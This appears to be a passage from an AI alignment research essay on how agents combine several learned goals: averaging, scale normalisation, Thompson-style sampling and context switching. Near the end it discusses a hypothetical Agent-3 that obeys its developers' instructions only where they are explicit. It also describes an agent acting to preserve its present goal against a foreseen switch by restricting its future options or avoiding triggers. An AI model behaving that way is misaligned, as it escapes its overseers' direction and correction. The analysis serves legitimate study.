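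In the coin level, both goals come with the same predictions, so their weights never change. Critch and Russell derive the fixed weighted sum as this special case, a result the economist John Harsanyi had proved earlier. But if training produced components that each combined a goal with its own beliefs about the world, an agent that served them all efficiently would gradually give more weight to the goals of the component that predicted best. To an observer, it would seem to be changing its values in response to factual evidence.

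### When averaging compromises

Suppose the agent can divide one unit of some resource between two goals with weights 0.6 and 0.4. Let *x* be the share that goes to the first goal. If value is proportional to the resource, the average is

0.6*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*) = 0.4 + 0.2*x*

which is highest at *x* = 1. The first goal gets everything. If value is instead the square root of the resource, the agent maximises 0.6√*x* + 0.4√(1 − *x*). At the best split, a little more resource is worth the same to both goals:

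0.3 / √*x* = 0.2 / √(1 − *x*)

This gives *x* / (1 − *x*) = 2.25, so the first goal gets about 69% and the second about 31%.

Whether the agent compromises depends on how each goal's value grows with the resource it receives. With weights of 0.501 and 0.499, the agent gives the first goal everything if value is linear in the resource, but 50.2% if value is the square root of the resource. With square roots, the shares are proportional to the squares of the weights, so a goal with 1% of the weight gets about 0.01% of the resource. The shares equal the weights if value is the logarithm of the resource. Kokotajlo's "weighted" company, which gives away part of its profits every year, therefore needs diminishing returns of some kind, because with linear values it would give away everything or nothing.

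In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) asks when it is safe to optimise a mixture like this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure of what people want tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure. In the main example, a robot has two possible goals. The first gives it a reward of 1 for each turn in the left square, and the second gives it the same reward for each turn in the right square. If the robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the first goal and 49.9% to the second, it goes left and stays there for ever.

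Armstrong argues that this is less unfair than it looks. If each goal was equally likely to end up with the higher probability, a supporter of either would have agreed to the rule in advance. Walking back and forth between the squares would only waste turns. But the argument fails if the correct goal is likely to be given a low probability, for instance because it is complicated and the prior penalises complexity. This is a concern for trained networks, because we have no reason to expect the inductive biases that favour an easily learnt goal to favour the intended one.

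Small changes to the example give very different results. If the reward for the *n*th turn in a square falls as 1/(log *n* + 1), the robot keeps returning to both squares for ever, as long as it discounts the future at all. If another square is worth 0.7 to the first goal and 0.5 to the second, the robot goes there, because the average is 0.60 instead of 0.50. The middle route in the coin level is a compromise of this kind, and it doesn't need diminishing returns. But if a square is worth 1.5 to the first goal and −0.1 to the second, the average is 0.70, and the robot goes there even though the second goal does worse than if the robot had never moved.

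Armstrong concludes that we need not unduly fear optimising a mixture if four conditions hold. The agent must use the whole mixture and not just its most probable goal, the mixture must include the ideal goal without unfairly penalising it, the goals must be on comparable scales, and any diminishing returns must be included. This assumes that the agent can't learn more about the goals. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah points out that if it can, optimising the current average is almost always worse.

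*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a reply to Armstrong's earlier posts on the subject, is more sceptical. If each goal in the mixture is slightly wrong, their average is just another slightly wrong goal, with no obvious reason to hold up under heavy optimisation. The equivalence proof supports this objection, since whatever can go wrong with a single imperfect goal can go wrong with an average. The post also stresses that a weight sets the rate at which the agent trades one goal against another, and does not guarantee that any goal is even partly satisfied. If the correct goal has less than half the weight, the agent can still choose an outcome that is as bad as possible for that goal because it is good enough for all the others.

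The discussion below the post includes an agent that gives equal weight to making paperclips and making staples. It could make an object that works as both, but only if that object doesn't take too much material. With linear value, a combined object that takes as much material as 1.5 paperclips scores an average of 0.67 per unit of material, compared with 0.5 for paperclips alone. If it takes more material than two paperclips, the agent makes only paperclips or only staples.

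Armstrong replied that the argument about half the weight assumes roughly linear goals. If the value of the correct goal drops steeply once something essential is lost, so does the average, and the agent will try to protect that thing. This helps only if the mixture includes a goal with that steep drop. A later defence of averaging, *bayesianism versus conservatism versus goodhart*, works out the consequences of different mistakes. A mistake about how many variables matter usually just rescales parts of the average. But leaving out an essential variable, or treating it as an ordinary good that the agent can trade away, can reduce the true value to zero.

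*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* suggests another reason for hope, which is that goals learnt from the same data should overlap, so it should be hard to satisfy some while completely failing others. The coin level shows that learning goals from the same data does not always prevent this, since the best route for each goal scores 0 for the other.

### The problem of scale

Multiplying all of R's scores by ten doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that cares only about R, but it can change the behaviour of an averaging agent. In the coin level, the averages become 0.6 for left, 4 for right and 0.42 + 2.8 = 3.22 for the middle, so the agent goes right instead of taking the middle route. It goes right whenever R's scores are multiplied by more than 3.5, and left when they are multiplied by less than about 0.64. Adding a constant to R's scores has no effect, because it changes every route's average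 by the same amount.

Multiplying R by ten has the same effect as changing the weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to about 0.13 and 0.87. This is not a problem for an agent with fixed weights, since the weight and the unit together express how much it cares about R. It is a problem for an agent whose weights are credences, because evidence may justify a credence of 0.4 in R, but the choice of unit needs a separate justification.

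Training can sometimes help relate the scales of C and R. If both are hypotheses about the number that the reward signal returns, they must return the same number at the end of a training level, which ties their scales together there. But if somebody infers the goals only from the agent's behaviour, R and ten times R fit the data equally well.

Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison, because they mostly discuss it for moral theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates it with a person who could kill one innocent person to save five, and who has equal credence in utilitarianism and in a theory that forbids killing the innocent. Which option has the higher average value depends on whether four extra deaths are worse under utilitarianism than a forbidden killing is under the other theory, and it isn't clear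 what could settle that.

Some theories share a unit. If one values only welfare and another values welfare and beauty, it is natural to let a unit of welfare count equally in both. This approach doesn't extend easily to theories with nothing in common. Another proposal is that all theories place actions on one universal scale of moral importance, but critics doubt that such a scale exists. Some philosophers give up on comparison and recommend following the most probable theory. The result of that rule depends on how finely one divides the theories. If C were split into two variants with identical scores and weights of 0.3 each, R would become the most probable goal at 0.4, while the average would stay the same.

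Without a common scale, the theory with the largest numbers tends to determine the choice. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* shows this with theories about population. Suppose an agent has 99% credence that average happiness is what matters and 1% credence that total happiness is. It can create one person with happiness 10 or a thousand people with happiness 1 each. The first option scores 10 under both theories. The second has a weighted average of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99, so the theory with 1% credence determines the choice. A theory that multiplied average happiness by two to the power of the population would do so with far less credence.

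This can happen even if the units are right, because more really is at stake under some theories. One response is to ignore very small probabilities, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and many small risks can add up to a large one. Another is to put an upper limit on value, but near that limit the agent would rather save some number of lives with a given probability than save any larger number with a probability 1% lower.

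### Putting goals on a common scale

A normalisation rule rescales the goals so that a chosen statistic of their scores is the same for every goal. Range normalisation equalises the gap between the best and worst scores. Variance normalisation equalises the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean score. In the coin level, either rule undoes the multiplication of R by ten and brings back the middle route.

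In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) tentatively favour variance normalisation. They give two formal versions of the idea that each theory should have an equal say, and find that variance normalisation is the only one of their candidates that follows from reasonable assumptions under both.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also argue against normalising each choice separately. With only two options, rescaling gives every theory that prefers one of them the same gap between the two, so the agent picks the option favoured by theories with more total credence, however much is at stake. Suppose three equally probable theories rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A, so the agent's pairwise choices form a cycle. Cotton-Barratt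 and colleagues prefer to normalise across all the choices the agent might face, weighting each by how likely the agent was to face it.

Critics object that this only moves the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there are infinitely many possible options, so the variance depends on how one weights them, and there may be no principled way to choose the weights. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* raises the related problem of duplicates. If the left route in the coin level has two identical doors and each counts as an option, C's influence relative to R's rises by about 7%, although nothing relevant has changed. Range normalisation is unaffected by duplicates, but its scale depends on the worst possible outcome, even if the agent would never bring it about.

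Another candidate sets the gap between the best policy and a random policy to be the same for every goal, but *Best utility normalisation method to date?* points out that "random policy" is not well defined. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested making one extra dollar worth the same to every theory, then noticed that this would eventually leave no money for a theory with diminishing returns. Such a theory values an extra dollar more when it has less money, so the rule would shrink its scores and give it even less.

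### Moral theories in a grid world

Ecoffet and Lehman tested some of these ideas by training agents on trolley problems in a small grid. The trolley moves one square to the right at each step, and the agent can walk to a switch that diverts it. In the basic version, the trolley will hit X people if the agent does nothing and one person if the agent diverts it. Under the utilitarian theory, these outcomes score −X and −1, and under the deontological theory, which counts only harm that the agent causes, they score 0 and −1. Other versions add the large man, a guard the agent has to lie to before it can push the large man, or a button that harms a great many people.

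They compared three ways of combining the theories. The table shows how each one behaves.

| Method | Higher stakes can outweigh lower credence | Chooses a compromise | Unaffected by multiplying one theory's scores | Unaffected by an option that no theory wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence-weighted sum | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nash voting | Not in a single choice | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Variance voting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

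Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once, and where the results kept changing, they showed the decision map they judged most representative. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how reliably such agents learn, but most entries in the table follow from the rules themselves.

The credence-weighted sum is an average. With credence *c* in utilitarianism, the agent diverts the trolley if *c*(X − 1) is greater than 1 − *c*. With five people on the track (X = 5), a credence above 0.2 is enough. Ecoffet and Lehman multiplied the deontological scores by ten, which does not change what that theory recommends but raises the required credence to about 0.71. An agent with equal credence in both theories then no longer diverts the trolley.

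In Nash voting, each theory is a separate learner with its own budget of votes. At every step it can vote for or against each action, and the action with the highest credence-weighted vote total wins. If there is only one choice to make, each theory does best by spending its whole budget on its favourite action. In a single trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence therefore always wins, whether there are two people on the track or ten. When the learners faced two trolley problems in a row on one budget, they became somewhat sensitive to the stakes in the first, because saving votes for the second could be the better choice.

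The same tactics prevent compromise. In the version with the large man, the agent either pushed him or did nothing, and almost never diverted the trolley, which was the compromise. Some compromises appeared when the theories were trained without information about which opponent they would face, because training could no longer tailor their votes to outvote a particular opponent.

In this scheme, credence multiplies the votes rather than the budgets. Ecoffet and Lehman use an example to explain why. Suppose credence multiplied the budgets instead, giving utilitarianism 0.6 and deontology 0.4, and casting *v* votes cost *v*². Utilitarianism would win by 0.77 votes to 0.63. But if the designer divided deontology into two variants that agree about this case, each with a budget of 0.2, together they would cast 0.89 votes and win.

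Variance voting takes the tactics away. Each theory's vote for an action has to reflect how much it values that action:

vote = credence × (value of the action − mean value of the actions) / σ

Here σ² is the variance of the theory's values across actions, averaged over the situations the agent encounters. The mean doesn't affect which action wins, so the agent is again maximising a weighted average, with each theory weighted by its credence divided by its σ. Once the σ values settle, the agent pursues a single summed goal. But σ depends on the situations the agent encounters, and therefore on its policy. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case where taking either of two actions changes the variances to favour the other, so a policy that always picks the winning action never settles.

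The button shows the main weakness of variance voting. Pressing it scores −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology, so it is never the best choice under either theory. Yet when the button was added to the basic problem, the agents did nothing in many cases where they had previously diverted the trolley. A simplified calculation shows why, treating the problem as a single choice with X drawn evenly between 1 and 10. Without the button, σ is about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology, and at equal credences the agent diverts the trolley if more than about six people are at risk. With the button, σ rises to about 140 and 4.5, and the agent would divert the trolley only if more than 32 people were at risk.

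The version with the guard exposed a mistake that is easy to make when averaging over several steps. Lying to the guard without then pushing the man is pointless for utilitarianism and slightly bad for deontology. Yet agents often did this when Ecoffet and Lehman trained the theories with Q-learning, a standard method that values an action on the assumption that the best action will follow. Utilitarianism voted strongly for the lie because its estimate assumed that it would also control the next step, but deontology outvoted it there. The goals have to be averaged under the policy that the agent will actually follow. When each theory instead learnt from the action that the agent took next, agents rarely lied without pushing, and Ecoffet and Lehman attribute the remaining cases to unstable training.

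## Drawing one goal and keeping to it, or drawing again

An averaging agent needs to know how many points for R are worth one point for C. An agent that draws a single goal and pursues it doesn't need this exchange rate, because each goal only has to rank the available routes. Thompson sampling is the best-known method of this kind, but its purpose is to learn which hypothesis is true, and an agent often learns nothing about whether a goal is the right one by pursuing it.

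### From drug trials to whole episodes

If doctors give everyone the drug that has done better so far, an unlucky start can rule out the better drug for good. If they split patients evenly to the end, half the patients get the worse drug even when the evidence against it is strong. Thompson meant to avoid both problems by matching each drug's share of patients to the current probability that it is the better one. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) quotes the hope behind this method, "a considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment". Thompson may not have had a random draw in mind. In the interview *Celebrating 70* (2012), the statistician Don Berry points out that Thompson wrote of fixing a fraction of patients, and did not quite say that chance should decide who got which drug.

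The modern version does use a draw. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three actions. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. For each action, the agent draws a plausible success rate from its posterior, then takes the action with the highest draw. It picks the first action about 82% of the time, the third about 18%, and the second almost never. Each action's chance of being picked equals the probability that it is the best. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would stay with the first and probably never find out whether the third was better.

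In a drug trial, one choice gives one result, but in reinforcement learning a result may depend on a long series of actions, so it matters how long the agent keeps each draw. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, studied a method that Strens had proposed in 2000. At the start of each episode (one complete run of the task), the agent draws one model of the environment from its posterior. It follows the best policy for that model until the episode ends, then updates the posterior and draws again. If the prior is right, the total reward the agent can expect to lose through ignorance grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

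A puzzle from Russo and colleagues, which closely resembles the coin level, shows why the agent should keep to the goal it draws. The agent starts in the middle of a chain of positions, with a reward at one end or the other, each equally likely. If the agent draws an end and walks all the way there, it knows where the reward is after one episode, because an empty end means the reward is at the other. If it redraws at every step, it wanders near the middle and takes at least 2^N episodes on average to find its first reward, where N is the number of steps from the middle to each end.

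Drawing can also beat averaging when there is something to learn. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a diver who has to move right at each of N steps to reach a chest, which is equally likely to hold treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1. Making the trip reduces the reward by 0.01. On average the chest is worth nothing, so an agent that maximises the average reward of the current episode never goes. An agent that draws a hypothesis for each episode assumes treasure about half the time, and then it heads for the chest. Even though it also has to learn which action moves it right, it can expect to know the best policy within 2N episodes, or 100 if N is 50. Choosing at random at every step would take about 2^50 episodes, more than a quadrillion. An averaging agent could also decide to make the trip if it planned for later episodes,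 since one trip would show it whether it could earn 0.99 in every episode after that.

Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) used neural networks to test keeping to one draw in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*. Their agent started near one end of a chain of N positions and had N + 9 steps to find a large reward at the far end. The network had several output branches, each with its own estimates of the actions' values. One version of the agent picked a branch at random for each episode and followed it throughout. Another version picked a new branch at every step but was otherwise identical.

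Each version ran for 2,000 episodes at each chain length, with three random seeds. An agent counted as having learned the task after completing 100 episodes with the best possible reward. Only the version that kept its draw did well on long chains. For a chain of N positions, Osband and colleagues put the expected learning time of any strategy that doesn't explore over several steps at 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes or more. That is 611 episodes for 20 positions, but over 2,000 for 22 and about half a million for 30.

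They built these chains to show the effect and used only three seeds. On 49 Atari games, the agent that held its draws reached human-level scores about 30% sooner on average than a standard agent that explored by taking occasional random actions, though their peak scores were similar. The experiment is ten years old, but the problem it illustrates follows from simple arithmetic and would affect any agent that redraws.

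### What redrawing costs in the coin level

Suppose that the coin is *n* steps to the left, the end of the level is *n* steps to the right, and the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4. If the agent has only *n* steps, it reaches a target only by moving the same way every time. A committed agent always does this. An agent that redraws at every step does it with probability

0.6ⁿ + 0.4ⁿ

which is 52% for two steps and about 0.6% for ten. The table also shows what happens if the redrawing agent can carry on until it reaches one of the targets.

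| Steps to each target | Reaches either target in that many steps | Average steps with no time limit | Reaches the coin first with no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 3.8 | 69% |
| 5 | 8.8% | 19 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 48 | 98% |

More time solves one problem and creates another. The slight bias towards the left adds up over many steps, so when the targets are ten steps away, the redrawing agent reaches the right-hand end first only 2% of the time. A committed agent would go there 40% of the time. Redrawing at every step therefore doesn't give each goal a chance equal to its weight, although each single draw does. (A posterior mixture policy that counts its own actions as evidence avoids all this, because its early steps settle the later ones.)

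Many tasks have no natural episodes, so someone has to decide how long to keep each draw. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, describe the trade-off. If the agent redraws too often, it may never learn the best policy, and each change of policy can hurt its performance. If it waits too long, it fails to use evidence it already has. Guo, Ho and Singh (2025), in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, recommend keeping one policy until the task ends if episodes are short, and redrawing at intervals if they are long. The method in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) keeps each draw for about as long as the agent needs to plan ahead.

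All three weigh consistency against fresh evidence. If no evidence about the goal will ever arrive, redrawing can't help the agent use it. The agent might still redraw between levels so that each goal gets a turn, but redrawing within a level only makes it less likely to finish anything.

### When a draw teaches nothing

Thompson's method gives the current patient a worse expected result in return for information that helps later ones. This makes no sense for the last patient in the trial, because giving that patient the drug that is probably worse lowers their chances and helps nobody else.

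An agent with several goals is in this position in every level if nothing it observes depends on which goal is correct. Suppose it draws R, heads right and reaches the end of the level. It has learned that it can get there, but not whether it should have gone for the coin. After a thousand such levels its weights are still 0.6 and 0.4. In the chain puzzles, by contrast, the agent saw whether there was a reward when it arrived.

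Without evidence, Thompson sampling reduces to what psychologists call probability matching. If a light flashes on the left 60% of the time and on the right 40%, people often guess left and right in about those proportions. They are right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, but would be right 60% of the time if they always guessed left. Ortega and Braun call probability matching "clearly a suboptimal strategy" for someone who knows the probabilities, but defend Thompson sampling by arguing that its user doesn't know them. The same figures apply in the coin level, where committed sampling has an expected average value of 0.52 and always going left has 0.6.

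Evidence can also come too late. Osband and Van Roy describe a choice between two actions, where one leads to the highest reward forever and the other leads to none. The agent learns which is which immediately after choosing, but can't go back. If each action is equally likely to be the good one, no method of choosing gives the agent better than even odds. Pursuing a drawn goal could be similarly irreversible if it used up something the other goal needed.

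Thompson sampling can also fail to collect evidence that is available. In an example from Russo and colleagues, one of several actions pays 1 and the others pay nothing. An extra action pays at most a half, but the amount shows which action pays 1. Thompson sampling never takes the extra action because it isn't the best under any hypothesis. With ten ordinary actions, it needs 5.5 tries on average to find the good one, while taking the extra action once would identify it.

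Asking which goal is correct is an action of this kind. A committed agent that has drawn C acts as if C were certainly correct, so it expects to gain nothing by asking. An averaging agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 expects 0.7 from the middle route and 1 if it learns the answer first, so it would give up as much as 0.3 to ask.

### A fair chance or a better average

The case for committed sampling of goals must therefore rest on something other than learning. Its main attraction is that the goals' scores don't need a common scale. Multiplying R's scores by ten changes what an averaging agent does, but a committed agent still goes left with probability 0.6. A theory with 1% of the weight and enormous scores can dominate an average, but it is drawn only 1% of the time. Committed sampling also leaves room for goals that averaging would ignore. Where an averaging agent would always go left,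 a committed agent still pursues R 40% of the time.

Committed sampling can never do better than averaging, though, when both are measured by the weighted average. Its expected score is an average over the policies it might draw, and the averaging agent can choose the best of these policies or a better one. Someone who rejects the common scale can reject this measure too. But they still have to explain why the agent should pass up the middle route, which scores higher on each goal than the draw does in expectation, a comparison that doesn't require a common scale.

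The other drawback is that the agent has a fixed chance of drawing the worst goal. Suppose that 1% of the weight is on a goal whose pursuit would be disastrous by the standards of all the others. A committed agent has a 1% chance of pursuing that goal in full, however bad the consequences are for the other 99%. An agent that draws again for each of 100 levels has a 63% chance of pursuing it at least once. An averaging agent counts the damage to the other goals, and takes the disastrous course only if the bad goal's scores are large enough to outweigh that damage. Committed sampling limits how often the agent pursues a bad goal, but not how much harm it does when it pursues one. I expect most designers would care more about limiting the harm.

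### Random dictators and favourite theories

Voting theorists call this rule random dictatorship. It draws one ballot at random and elects that voter's favourite option. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options and no ties in the voters' rankings, it is the only kind of rule that both gives voters no reason to misstate their preferences and always elects an option that everyone ranks first. Removing the incentive to misstate preferences would matter for a scheme such as Ecoffet and Lehman's Nash voting, where the theories can vote tactically. It matters less if the goals are just functions in a planner, which cannot misstate their preferences. Random dictatorship is also bad at finding compromises, because an option that every voter ranks a close second never wins.

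Following the most credible moral theory also avoids the need for a common scale, but without using chance. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that this rule gives consistent choices over time, while its main rivals either expose the agent to moral versions of a money pump or need a way to compare values between theories. In the coin level, an agent following this rule always goes left.

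In a more detailed version of the rule, when several theories tie as most credible, the agent follows the one it has gone longest without violating. With weights of exactly 0.5 each, the agent may start with either goal. But its first choice violates the other goal, so it then has to keep to the one it started with, as a committed sampler does after its draw. If the favourite theory permits several options, less credible theories can decide between them.

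Away from ties, the two rules respond very differently to small changes in the weights. Moving C from 0.49 to 0.51 barely affects a sampling agent, but it reverses the choice of an agent that follows its favourite theory. Splitting C into two equal variants makes R the favourite but doesn't affect a sampling agent. Gustafsson has since come to doubt the favourite-theory rule, arguing in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) that in some cases it leads to a series of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite choices would have.

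A method from drug trials connects the two rules. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* describes a version of Thompson sampling that raises each probability to some power before rescaling and drawing. Powers below 1 make the shares more equal, and powers above 1 increase the largest share. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, squaring them raises the chance of going left to 69%, and the fifth power raises it to 88%. As the power grows without limit, the agent ends up always following the goal with the largest weight. Statisticians are interested in such changes partly because plain Thompson sampling can produce too many false positives, as *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) explains.

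### Copies share a draw

A thousand copies of one trained network all have the same parameters, and so the same goal if training gave the network one. An observer who gives the coin a probability of 0.6 should expect all thousand copies to go left with probability 0.6 and all thousand to go right with probability 0.4. If the company instead trains a thousand networks from different starting values, and each independently pursues the coin with probability 0.6, about 600 will go left, give or take 15 or so. The chance that ten of these networks, chosen at random, all pursue the same goal is 0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.6%, by the same formula as for ten steps in a row.

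Copies of a network share only what training fixed. If the network itself draws a goal at the start of each run, copies that use different random numbers can draw different goals.

For simple models, separate training can provably give independent draws. Russo and colleagues describe linear models that each start from a separate random draw from the prior and learn from data with separate random noise added. Given the same history of actions and results, the fitted models are independent draws from the posterior. No such proof covers deep networks, but Osband and colleagues found that random starting values were enough to make the branches of their network generalise differently to new situations. They warn that this will not work everywhere. Their branches also shared part of the network, which tends to make them more alike than fully separate networks.

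Even fully separate networks are independent only for an observer who knows how often the training method produces each goal, because they share any bias in that method. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that 90% of networks pursue the coin and that 30% do. The probability for any one network is again 0.6, but if the first goes left, the probability for the second rises to 0.75. Before any network is observed, the chance that ten all share a goal is 19%, compared with 0.6% if they were independent.

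This affects the risk from a rare bad goal. Suppose training produces one with a known probability of 1%. With 100 copies of one network, there is a 99% chance that none has the bad goal and a 1% chance that all do. With 100 separately trained networks, there is a 63% chance that at least one has it, but almost no chance that most do. The expected number with the bad goal is one in both cases. Copies are safer if a single bad agent can do all the damage, but separate networks are safer if the others can outvote or stop it. Copies could not do this because they would all have the same goal.

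## Pursuing different goals in different contexts

A switching agent's goal depends on the context, whereas a sampling agent picks its goal at random. Someone who has tested a switching agent in only one context may not suspect that it has a second goal.

### Weighted and if-else compromises

Agent-3, an imagined future AI system, could combine several goals through what Kokotajlo calls a weighted compromise (averaging) or an if-else compromise (switching). A company makes an if-else compromise, for example, if it turns to disaster relief only when a disaster strikes in front of its staff.

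Another of Kokotajlo's examples is a person who gives in easily to social pressure and has two social circles, one at work and one in an activist group. At work, this person adopts their colleagues' goals and doesn't think about the politics of what the employer does. Among the activists, they adopt the activists' goals. They therefore miss easy chances to help one group while they are with the other. For example, they don't consider that the employer might be able to help the activists' cause at almost no cost to its profits, or that the activists might have useful comments on a planned advertising campaign.

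Which goal an agent pursues can also depend on how obviously its goals conflict. Kokotajlo describes a company that does whatever its humanitarian mission blatantly requires, and otherwise does whatever is most profitable. Agent-3 might treat its developers' written instructions the same way. It would follow them in the 5% of cases where they were explicit, and in the other 95% it would do whatever training tended to reinforce.

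Kokotajlo and the two co-forecasters estimated how likely each kind of compromise was to feature prominently in Agent-3's goals. Their estimates were 80%, 90% and 80% for if-else compromises, and 40%, 90% and 80% for weighted ones. These are guesses about a hypothetical system, and the forecasters describe themselves as extremely uncertain. They also don't treat the two kinds as mutually exclusive, since someone who gives each a probability of 90% must think it at least 80% likely that both feature prominently.

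An agent can have both because its weights can depend on the context *c*. It then chooses the outcome *x* that maximises

Σₖ wₖ(*c*) Uₖ(*x*)

An averaging agent with fixed weights uses the same wₖ in every context. In each context, a switching agent gives one goal a weight of 1 and the rest 0. Intermediate agents have weights that shift with the context but never reach 0 or 1.

### The missed-trade test

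Suppose that in context 1 the agent can give up 0.01 of goal A to gain 1 of goal B. An agent that weights the goals equally values this trade at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.495, so it accepts. A switcher that pursues only A in context 1 declines, because it counts only the loss of 0.01. In context 2, where the switcher pursues only B, it can give up 0.01 of B to gain 1 of A, and it declines again.

| Agent | Change in A | Change in B |
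|---|---|---|
| Averages with equal weights | +0.99 | +0.99 |
| Switches | 0 | 0 |

The switcher ends up with 0.99 less of each goal than it could have had. The same thing happens in the coin level. Across two levels, one with the coin close and one with it far away, an agent that goes left and then right scores 1 for C and 1 for R. If the routes have the same scores in both levels, an agent that takes the middle route twice scores 1.4 for each.

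A single refusal is weak evidence that an agent switches goals by context, because an agent that cares only about A would also decline the offer in context 1. An averaging agent declines the offer in context 1 only if its weight on B is below about 1%, and the offer in context 2 only if its weight on A is below about 1%. The weights sum to one, so no fixed weights explain both refusals. An agent that draws a new goal in each context could decline both offers by chance. With equal weights, the probability of this is one in four for one pair of offers and about one in a million for ten pairs.

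The reasoning behind the test comes from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on what people lose when their choices don't fit any consistent set of values. In one example, a hospital administrator wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If the administrator pays $1,000,000 for a transplant that saves one child but refuses $10,000 for hygiene training that would save an expected 100 patients, the same money could have saved more people. Setting aside options too large for the budget, an administrator who never misses such a gain acts as if every life had the same price, even if they never think about a price.

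The same goes for trades between two goods. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples for nothing. She paid 4 apples for each orange and sold oranges for 2 or 3. A switcher's exchange rates are much further apart. In context 1 it acts as if a unit of A were worth more than 100 units of B, and in context 2 as if it were worth less than a hundredth of a unit. (An outsider might also be able to exploit this with a money pump, but the switcher misses these gains even if nobody tries to.)

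Two other kinds of agent can fail the test without being switchers. The first doesn't notice the opportunities, which may be true of the person with two social circles. If they would accept an offer as soon as somebody pointed it out, they care about both sides and just failed to notice it. An experimenter should therefore state each offer in full. The second is unsure what its user wants and treats the context as evidence. It could reasonably conclude that this user wants A in context 1 and B in context 2, and so decline both offers. If it is right, nobody wanted the gains it gave up.

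### Whether switching is incoherent

We can describe the switcher as maximising a single function of the context and the outcome:

V(*c*, *x*) = A(*x*) if *c* is context 1, and B(*x*) if *c* is context 2

Accepting either offer would score −0.01 on this function, while declining scores 0. Judged by V, the switcher has made no mistake and lost nothing.

Many ordinary preferences change with context. Someone who wants tea in winter and iced water in summer is consistent, because the weather changes what a drink is worth to them. Switching is inconsistent only if the context makes no difference to the value of the outcome. Suppose A is money and only the final bank balance matters. A pound gained in context 2 is then worth as much as a pound gained in context 1, and the switcher ends up with less money than they could have had.

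The objection to this rewriting is that it would make any behaviour coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, citing Rohin Shah, that an agent could always have a utility function that rates its actual history above every other. Even Alice is coherent if she most values making exactly those three trades in that order. If switching is coherent only in this sense, its coherence doesn't distinguish it from any other behaviour.

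A rule with two contexts and two goals is short and predicts choices nobody has seen yet, whereas a function built to favour one particular history has to contain that history and can't predict what comes next until someone adds it. Langosco and colleagues use a similar distinction in their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation, which counts behaviour as goal-directed only if a mixture over reward functions predicts it better than a mixture over "devices", which are policies with no goal behind them. Their reward functions depend on the state of the environment, and the state can include the context, so a goal that switches with context qualifies.

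As a simple example, suppose an agent makes a series of choices between two options, and the device mixture treats every possible series as equally likely. The reward mixture gives the switching rule a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and the rule predicts each choice with probability 0.9. If ten choices all fit the rule, it contributes 0.001 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.00035 to the reward mixture, less than the device mixture's 1/2¹⁰ = 0.00098. After 20 such choices, the rule's contribution is more than 100 times the device mixture's probability. A reward function made to fit one history doesn't gain this advantage, because there are as many of these functions as there are histories, so each must have a tiny prior.

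This shows that a switching rule can describe an agent well, but not whether the agent cares about the context itself. One way to find out is to offer both trades as a package before either context arises. An agent that cares about its final totals of A or B should accept, since it gains 0.99 of each, while one that really maximises V should refuse.

A second article, AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence still pushes agents towards pursuing goals, even though any behaviour maximises something. I think whether anything pushes a switcher towards averaging depends on how training scores it. If the score is the final total of A and B, each refusal lowers it by nearly a full point, so training should make refusals rarer. But if training scores each context only by its own goal, for instance by judging code on whether it passes tests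 and conversation on users' ratings, then refusing gets the best score, and training gives the agent no reason to serve one goal while pursuing the other.

### When the agent foresees the switch

An agent in context 1 may know that its goal will change in context 2. It could protect its present goal, accept the change, or compromise between the two goals. Which of these makes sense depends on how far into the future its present goal extends.

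Suppose that in context 1 the agent wants as much A as possible over all time. It can foresee that it will neglect A after the switch, so it has a reason to prevent it. If switching would reduce the total by 1 unit of A, the agent should be willing to give up any smaller amount to avoid that loss, either by staying in context 1 or by restricting what it can do later. Once in context 2, it has the same kind of reason to undo these precautions. The agent could waste a lot of effort this way without advancing either goal. It might also avoid whatever triggers the switch. The company with the humanitarian mission, for example, would have a reason not to investigate harms that it would then have to act on.

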